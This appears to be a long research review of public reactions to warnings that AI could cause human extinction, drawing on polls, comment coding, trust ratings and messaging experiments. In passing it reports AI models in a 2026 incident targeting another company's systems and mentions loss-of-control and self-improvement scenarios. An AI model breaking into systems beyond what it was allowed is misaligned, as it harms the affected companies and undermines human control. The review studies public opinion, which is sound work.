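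"Not extinction" is the hardest theme to classify, because most of these answers denied the conclusion without saying where the reasoning went wrong. A few people gave more detail, such as one who expected governments to harm their own citizens with AI long before any AI acted on its own. The rest might have rejected a premise, trusted a sceptic or found the idea too strange to consider.

Only ten or so people relied on an obvious cue, saying that the worry came from films or other fiction. This doesn't show that cues hardly matter. Rethink Priorities reports no theme for attacks on the signatories' motives, but if people saw only the sentence, they had nobody in particular to distrust. It also didn't code the reasons given by people who agreed, who are the ones who might have been following the experts. Many of them just repeated that AI was risky.

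### Agreement, worry and what comes to mind

The larger 2023 poll also shows that agreeing with the statement is different from expecting a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the average was 26%. About 13% of people said there was no chance. Since 26% of people disagreed with the statement, at least about half of them must have thought extinction was at least possible, which fits the large number who objected to the ranking.

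Agreeing with the statement also did not mean that people worried much about AI day to day. In the same poll, 68% said they worried at most a little about the effects of AI on their lives or on society. A person can agree with an alarming statement, especially one that hundreds of experts have signed, without thinking much more about it.

AI also comes to mind much less readily than other dangers. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. In results adjusted for the make-up of the population, 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. A year earlier, about 17% chose AI when the polling company YouGov offered a list of possible causes.

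The difference is larger than it looks, because most people in the 2024 survey named three causes, while most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked two. This should have made every item less common in the YouGov poll. Climate change was less common there, at 38%, but AI was more common. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In the second case, seeing AI on the list would show them that it was an acceptable answer, as the low-probability buttons may have done in the AI Impacts poll.

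### Comments on news sites, YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News

People write online comments without a researcher asking, which is one advantage comments have over surveys. But no one seems to have reliably counted how often commenters attack someone's motives, appeal to science fiction or reply to a premise. Anthis and colleagues describe research on public discussion of AI at scale as still relatively small, and most studies of it count topics, emotions or kinds of harm.

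The largest study of comments comes from YouTube. Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected 32,707 comments on 44 popular videos from between December 2022 and February 2024. They removed comments in other languages and those under 50 characters, which left 21,817. Two people coded the comments independently. To check how well they agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

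κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement score was 0.824. Assuming they would have agreed on one comment in six by chance, they agreed on about 85% of the comments.

The coding was careful, but it doesn't show whether commenters were judging the source or the argument. The six themes are jobs, AI's power to solve problems, its lack of creativity and feeling, misinformation, existential threat and privacy. A comment that the world is ending and one that explains how AI might escape human control could both fall under existential threat. The finding that 70% of comments were negative doesn't settle this either, because a negative comment may attack AI, the companies or the people giving the warning.

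The cleaning may also have removed many of the comments most relevant here. The 50-character minimum cut about 10,200 comments, nearly a third of those in English. It would have removed "He only wants funding", which has 21 characters, but usually kept a detailed reply to a premise. Mahmoud and colleagues also dropped 939 comments that fitted more than one theme.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) covers posts in two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. One of its themes is social influence, and the examples include consensus cues, such as posts telling others to "check the discussion" or see what people are saying. But people who join a forum about AI's dangers are mostly worried already, and the study coded for harm and distress rather than reasons for doubt. *From paperclips to bombs* looks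 at the framing of AI risk in 884 posts on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated the subject for years. Those posts are essays by members of an unusually well-informed community, not readers' reactions to a warning.

The closest thing to the missing count is a tally of 199 comments on a 2026 New York Times guest essay by Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI development. Claude Fable, a language model made by Anthropic, sorted every comment with at least two upvotes into one of 29 themes. Eight comments called the alarm a product or marketing hype, eight drew on science fiction and other literature, and 16 said that AI isn't really an agent and doesn't want anything. Six discussed unplugging or isolating the systems.

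These numbers don't measure the shares of commenters who judged the source or the argument. For example, the eight comments about marketing questioned the motives behind the warning. Eight others also attacked motives, but in a way that supported the warning, by saying that money and greed would keep the AI race going whatever anyone said. References to science fiction are also ambiguous. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the misbehaviour of OpenAI's models "the stuff of sci-fi" while treating it as real. A commenter who mentions Skynet may mean that the danger is imaginary or that it is becoming real.

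The ranking of themes also depends on whether one counts comments or upvotes. The theme that AI is not an agent had the most comments but ranked ninth by upvotes, with 200. The eight comments about greed received 547 upvotes in total. Upvotes reflect what other readers liked, and comments posted early have more time to collect them.

People who have no count of comments rely on impressions. Some regular readers of YouTube comments, Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, say they constantly see the claims that AI is not an agent and that the alarm is marketing. In the New York Times sample, those two themes made up 24 of the 199 comments. *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*, a LessWrong post from 2023, describes that newspaper's comments on AI risk as generally either dismissive or full of vague anxiety about technology. In the 2026 sample,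 only four of the 199 comments fell under the theme that the threat is overblown. Opinion may have changed since 2023, but one writer's impression and one model's sorting of a single comment section are too different to show that it has.

### Coding an invented comment

Suppose that a reader leaves this comment under an article about the 2023 statement. It is invented, but each part resembles things that people do write:

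> Funny how the people selling AI keep warning us about it. It only does what we program it to do, and if it goes wrong we pull the plug. This is Terminator stuff. Fix the climate first.

A coder could divide it as follows:

| Part of the invented comment | Code | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| The people selling AI are the ones warning about it | Motive | Relies on a cue |
| AI does only what people program it to do | Control | Addresses a premise about AI's goals |
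| People can pull the plug | Control | Addresses a premise about stopping AI |
| It is like *Terminator* | Science fiction | Relies on a cue |
| The climate comes first | Other priorities | Ranks priorities |

Rethink Priorities' scheme would count the comment under the themes of control, science fiction and other priorities. It has no theme for the attack on motives, and it would count the two replies about control as one, although they dispute different steps of the argument. A scheme that allows one theme per comment would discard most of the comment. The writer would count as someone who judges the source if the coder picked the opening line, or as someone who weighs the argument if the coder picked the second sentence.

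Real comments mix reasons in the same way. Under Schneier's post, one reader dismissed worried people as "emotional fretters" (a remark about the source), said that driving is far more dangerous (a ranking), and argued that software is harmless unless people misuse it (a premise).

A better count would allow several codes per comment, keep the short comments, and record whose motives a writer attacks and whether the comment supports or rejects the warning. Researchers would need about 860 randomly chosen comments to estimate a share of around 10% to within two percentage points. They should take them from many articles, since people in one comment section answer each other and often repeat the same points.

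### Few readers comment, and reasons may come afterwards

Even a perfect count would describe only commenters, who are a small and unusual part of the audience. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the most popular of their 44 videos had about 6.4 million views and that no video had more than 6,958 comments, so the most popular one had at most one comment for every 920 views. This is not an exact share of viewers, because some people watch twice and some comment several times, but most viewers did not comment. People who feel strongly or enjoy arguing are probably more likely to write. A survey that asks everyone for a reason largely avoids this problem, so the 342 answers are better evidence about ordinary doubters than thousands of comments would be.

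The other difficulty affects both surveys and comments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, so position influenced their choices. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases give whatever explanation seems plausible.

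If something similar happens with AI, written reasons could make people look more interested in the argument's premises than they are. Someone might dismiss the warning within a second because it sounds like a film, then write "we can always turn it off" because that seems more respectable. Written reasons could also understate people's interest in the premises. A person who has read a lot about AI may not feel like explaining their reasoning in a survey, and may write only that the experts are exaggerating.

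People also leave out things they believe. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 48% of people leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm, yet in the later survey only 8.8% of those who disagreed with the statement mentioned benefits. The surveys involved different people, but hope about AI seems unlikely to be that rare among those who reject a warning about it. Most of them probably thought of other reasons first and wrote those.

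Rethink Priorities acknowledges that stated reasons may be rationalisations, and adds that people may have several reasons for the same view, each sufficient on its own. Someone who believes both that AI can be switched off and that climate change matters more could give up the first belief and still disagree with the statement. The first reason could be sincere even though their disagreement didn't depend on it.

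An experiment could test how much people's views depend on the reasons they write. Researchers would ask people who reject the warning to explain why, then show half of them a reply to the reason they gave and the other half an equally good reply to a reason they did not give. If people's views depend on their written reasons, the first group should change its answers more.

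## Trust in the people who give the warning

People usually know who is giving a warning about AI and where that person works, so they can judge the warning by what they think of AI researchers and AI companies. Americans trust AI researchers less than other scientists.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The team used 13 items, each scored from 1 to 5, covering five dimensions: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects its mistakes and benefits people. The team asked 1,538 adults about climate scientists in November 2023, and asked 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 about AI scientists and scientists in general. Researchers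 affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) had developed the scale and found that its dimensions predict support for funding science.

AI scientists had the lowest overall ratings in both years. These are seven of the 13 averages, with higher numbers always more favourable:

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
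| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating to one part of the prudence dimension, the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists received their lowest score in either year on this item. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 36% of Americans agreed with a similar statement about science in general, that it "replaces older problems with new ones".

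But prudence doesn't stand out as clearly as that explanation suggests. AI scientists scored 0.52 points below scientists in general on unintended consequences and 0.59 below on trustworthiness, but almost the same on cutting corners. People mostly accept that AI scientists are competent but are less sure that these scientists are trustworthy or share their values.

Low ratings like these don't necessarily lead people to dismiss warnings about extinction. People who think AI scientists cause unintended problems may find it easier to believe that those scientists could lose control of what they build, while people who doubt the scientists' honesty may hear the same warning as a sales pitch. Walter and colleagues related the ratings to support for research funding, not to belief in warnings, so their results can't show which reaction is more common.

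Politics explains little of the distrust of AI scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but in 2025 they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. This gap may have changed since senators from both parties took up the subject in September 2026.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many critics think company leaders gain from the alarm. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI sounds either hypocritical or as if it is using fear as marketing. Critics make several versions of this charge, which predict different behaviour.

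In one version, the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode calls them free marketing for companies that need to justify their valuations before going public. If such marketing worked for AI companies in general, those making the most money from AI should warn the most. In 2023 they mostly did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, said he had never worried about the technology. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

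Critics can answer that the smaller companies had more to gain. Nvidia sells chips whatever people believe about superintelligence, while a young company raising billions has to persuade investors that it will build something extraordinary. So the pattern is evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but much weaker evidence against the charge as it applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, its current chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that he told a conference the same year that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He had no chatbot to sell then, though fear of AI may have helped him recruit researchers and donors for OpenAI. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very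 successful product, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. These statements could mean that he warned only while it helped him, or that he changed his mind.

In another version, Bode argues that companies want regulation that makes life harder for smaller and foreign competitors. There is some evidence of such an interest. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of another company's model). A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business, but it would also address Amodei's stated fears about authoritarian governments and cyberattacks. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models. When a rule would serve both a company's safety concerns and its profits,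 the company's support for the rule is weak evidence of which matters more to the company.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which responded to damaging findings by asking for more research. In his account, AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. If they do this to delay regulation, we would expect them to oppose binding rules, and Google, OpenAI and Meta did oppose SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. The explanation fits less well with what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a request for the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development, though the request doesn't yet require either company to do anything.

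Warnings can also harm the company whose staff give them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation to investors. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* treats the statement as a threat, a reaction that an advertiser would be unlikely to want.

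Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon is weaker evidence that talking about extinction harms those who do it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove guardrails from its AI. Anthropic faced this for refusing a customer's demand, not for talking about extinction, and its valuation still rose to nearly $1 trillion.

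The critics' best reply is that a company can benefit from its employees' fear, even if that fear is sincere, when it makes the products look powerful and the managers look responsible. Proof that Hubinger believes what he wrote would not answer this criticism. The companies also keep building the thing they warn about, which supports the critics. The usual defence is that less careful rivals would build it anyway. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to win would say the same thing.

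Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose calm words for the press but express fear in private. This suggests that the warnings are not advertising, because an advertiser would express more fear in public than in private, but it is only one former employee's account.

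### What a bad motive does to testimony and to an argument

Suppose the critics are right about the motive. How far a listener should discount the warning then depends on how much likelier the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

A listener might put the danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert might have an 80% chance of giving the warning if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. Hearing this expert's warning should multiply the listener's odds by four, which raises the estimate to about 31%. A chief executive who profits from alarm might have the same 80% chance of giving the warning if the danger were real, but a 60% chance if it were not. Hearing the executive's warning should raise the estimate only from 10% to about 13%.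 If the executive would have given the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to think the danger is smaller than it seemed before the warning, so someone who lowers their estimate because a company has something to sell has overcorrected. The same discount applies to reassurance from people who profit when the public is calm, such as an executive whose company sells AI chips.

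An argument doesn't depend on the speaker's word in this way. Thorstad's objections to the argument that power helps with almost any goal would be equally strong whether Amodei or anyone else made it. But an argument can depend partly on trust when the evidence for a premise comes from AI companies. They run many of the tests on their own models, and outsiders often have to trust them to report the results fairly. The July 2026 incident is easier to check because the models targeted another company, Hugging Face. A reader who distrusts AI companies has good reason to discount findings that only those companies can confirm, but not the whole argument.

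### Coxon's resignation and the price of speaking

Speakers can try to show they are sincere by giving something up. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he gave up his shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any.

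A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any shares, which someone who only wanted to raise its share price would be unlikely to do. His departure is therefore evidence against the charge that his warning was marketing. He may have had other motives, since he still has shares in OpenAI, became famous within days, and may have disliked the job. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) treats his sacrifice as part of a pitch for regulation and calls him a "random guy" whom television presented as an expert.

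People can also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically improve their own abilities. Both fears are forecasts, and giving up his shares did not make him a better forecaster, though four months at Anthropic may have shown him how capable its models were.

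Coxon's best-known claim, however, is that his colleagues, the people building AI, sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He is a good witness to their beliefs because he worked at two leading AI companies, and people who stayed at Anthropic backed him up. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". This is good evidence that some of the people closest to the technology are afraid of it. Whether their fear is justified is a separate question, and readers can easily confuse the two.

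The shares Coxon gave up don't explain why so many people saw his warning, because his post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given them up. Seniority and blunt language don't explain it either. Lichtenberg counts more than 100 million views of Coxon's post within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, a more senior safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in two days.

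Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered, because most Americans had turned against new data centres by then. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against the warning. View counts also measure only attention, so they don't show how many people believed it.

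### A letter that was cheaper to sign

People usually give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that progress could exceed people's ability to understand or control the systems. Senior executives were among those who signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

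Signing the letter probably carried little risk for Anthropic's staff, since their chief executive had signed it and the company publicly supported it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays a rough count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or they may have found it easier to say so.

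In a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (about 24%) are not publicly named. Perhaps they expected their employers or the public to react badly, which would suggest that signing was risky. But anonymity let them avoid that risk, so their signatures are weaker signals of sincerity than the named ones. Coxon signed publicly under his own name six weeks before he resigned.

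The signatures also don't show how many employees expect extinction. The text they signed never mentions extinction, and thezvi thinks the omission was deliberate, so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by employees and former employees, had explicitly listed human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI.

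### Blunt or cautious wording

The wording of "Pacing the Frontier" started an argument about how to make people believe a warning. The signatories opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". In a response quoted by thezvi, Nate Soares complained that they were still softening the message. He thought their opening was a strange way to describe experts' disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

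Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think of models breaking into other companies' computers, while the signatories meant machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, but defended it because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories.

On this account, a cautiously worded statement gains credibility from the people who sign it but leaves out some of what they could have told readers. The caution may also reduce trust later, because readers who discover that the signatories were more frightened than they admitted could reasonably wonder what else they had left out. This was part of Coxon's complaint about executives.

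Hubinger wrote bluntly about what might happen, but he didn't call it certain. He put the probability at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best. This seems a sensible way to separate how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is. We can't tell from the reactions whether it worked, because people who called the post a blunder or a marketing trick may still have become more worried.

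A related debate is whether climate scientists lose credibility when they campaign. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 of them, cites evidence that they can recommend policies without losing the public's trust, particularly widely accepted policies such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. A call to halt AI development may be too contentious for that evidence to apply.

### Experiments that change the messenger

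Two recent experiments on environmental topics kept a text the same and changed its source. Neither was about extinction, so they can serve only as comparisons.

The comparison closer to AI comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn. They showed Americans a short text saying either that AI could greatly reduce the energy used by buildings or that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. The text cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read nothing. The 2,142 people in the final sample then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. These are the differences from the control group, which averaged 8.5:

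| Text | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content moved people a lot and the source hardly at all. Among about 14 outcomes, the source made a significant difference only to whether people preferred a fridge with AI. With that many outcomes, the odds of at least one such result by chance are about even. (One sentence in the discussion says that the messenger did matter, but the abstract and the results say the opposite.)

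The two sources in this test differed little. Both versions gave the same figures, and the news article was reporting research, so readers could credit scientists either way. Neither source had anything to sell. A chief executive about to sell shares and an employee who has just given theirs up differ much more, and that difference might have a larger effect.

The climate comparison comes from Kim, whose experiment also tested the byline. Her readers saw an article about flooding in Miami attributed to either ChatGPT or "James Preston", an invented climate scientist. Afterwards, 88% of those who saw ChatGPT's name and 97% of those who saw a human's could identify it. But the name had no significant effect on how far readers accepted the message (0.11 points lower for ChatGPT on a seven-point scale) or supported climate policies (0.01 points lower).

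The average combined opposite reactions. ChatGPT's name lowered support for the policies by 0.34 points among people with little faith in AI's reliability and raised it by 0.32 among those with a lot of faith. An AI company's name on a warning could divide readers in the same way, so researchers who reported only the average might wrongly conclude that the source made no difference.

Kim's main comparison was between an article that explained the evidence and one that relied on expert authority. Because the articles' text differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messenger. The explanation raised acceptance by 0.20 points more than the appeal to experts did (p = .02). The gap in policy support was only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The difference in acceptance was also small compared with the effect of reading either article, which raised acceptance by 0.81 points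 relative to reading an unrelated one.

The explanation raised acceptance by 0.31 points among people with low trust in scientists and not at all among people with high trust. A list of expert names is least likely to persuade distrustful readers, and Walter and colleagues' ratings suggest that AI scientists face more such readers than most scientists do.

Kim's readers did not find the version that explained the evidence significantly more credible, but they felt less strongly that it was trying to manipulate them or make up their minds for them. The experts quoted in the other version called the science "unequivocal" and its conclusions "indisputable", so this confident tone, rather than the use of experts, may have caused some of the pressure readers felt. If so, people who warn about AI might do better to explain their evidence and admit their doubts. That would be harder for them than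 for Kim's climate scientists, who could cite data from tide gauges and satellites, because nobody can yet measure the goals of an AI system that hasn't been built.

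## The effects of headlines, videos and an hour's talk

Most people probably first hear the claim that AI could cause human extinction in a headline or a short clip, which has little room for the argument's premises. People who weigh the argument should respond more to an hour-long talk that sets out the premises and answers objections than to a few lines of news. Researchers have tested headlines, articles, videos and one hour-long event, but they asked different people different questions, so the results can be compared only roughly.

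### The distraction argument

The largest experiments on headlines were designed to test the distraction argument. Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru goes further and sees the alarm as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

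The argument is about the effects of discussing extinction, so it could be right even if the danger is real. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from two premises. The first is that discussing extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

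Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist, because work such as removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Anyone can check which bills the governor signed, though a reader who goes by motive might discount all this because one of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

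Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that concerns individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some people saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few opening lines. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

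The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted these readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. This is how the extinction headlines changed those ratings:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
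|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. After they corrected for testing so many, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result here that favours the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance (p = .051). The two impact results average to a fall of about 0.16 points, give or take roughly 0.2, so any real fall is probably small. In June, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

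The rise in perceived capability is hard to interpret because Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could give a higher answer because they now thought AI *could* destroy humanity, without thinking that it would. They noticed the ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

The experiments also don't settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that distraction could still occur in funding, agenda-setting and regulation. If a newspaper runs a story on extinction instead of one on biased hiring software, its readers miss the second story, and a comparison with people who saw no headlines doesn't measure that loss. In a University of Zurich statement,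 Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

On social media Hoes was less careful and called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious but uses it to defend the study, arguing that any bias she had would have pushed her towards the opposite result. This is a fairly good credibility cue, because researchers have less reason to exaggerate a finding that helps people they disagree with.

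### News items and videos

Hoes and Gilardi used rating scales, which don't convert into a change in probability. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about existential risk, asked for percentages. Its *Paper Summary* describes Alexia Georgiadis's survey of 500 American and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group read an article, such as a 500-word explanation from Vox, or watched a video, such as a clip of Elon Musk. Afterwards, people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

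Everyone in these surveys saw something about AI, so we can't tell how much estimates would have risen if people had simply answered twice. Georgiadis also asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing the material, and about 40% added AI or moved it up the list. But someone who had just watched a video about AI ending humanity could do that just by remembering the video. The 40% also excludes anyone who moved AI down the list, so careless answers could only raise the figure.

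In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items, again showing each item to 50 people. This time it also asked whether people trusted the outlet. More than 80% had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. AI entered or rose on the lists of 52% of those who read *The Economist* and about 30% of those who saw either Fox item. The Observatory suggested that reputable outlets persuade people more.

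Its own probability estimates fit that idea poorly. The Fox video raised the average estimate by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. Two articles in *Time*, which readers presumably trusted about equally, raised it by 11 points and 4 points. Each group also had only 50 people, so a gap between 48% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points, and most of the differences between items could be due to chance.

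Each outlet carried a different piece, so trust in the source varied along with the content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the article that raised estimates by 11 points called for shutting AI development down. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and a commenter on its first summary noted that 74% of the panel had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, so the Fox video might have been more persuasive with an audience that likes Fox.

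A master's dissertation at Oxford had a better design. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control, but one was frightening, one hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Afterwards, 9% of its readers chose the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

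Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect. The hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the risk, so even someone who ignored the tone and weighed only the content should have given a lower answer after reading it. The results therefore don't show that tone matters more than argument. Johanna also used only one article for each tone, and warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

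### Believing a warning and acting on it

A person can raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 10% to 20% and do nothing about it. Campaigners care more about whether people sign petitions or write to politicians, and a message that changes beliefs may do little to prompt such action. Hoes and Gilardi asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their published article focuses on beliefs.

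For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

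Jobs ranked first among the themes, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these habits affect how people respond to AI.

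The method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored around the middle. People were also predicting their own behaviour, and focus groups gave a reason to doubt those predictions for jobs, the winning theme. Participants who cared about jobs rarely connected the problem with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

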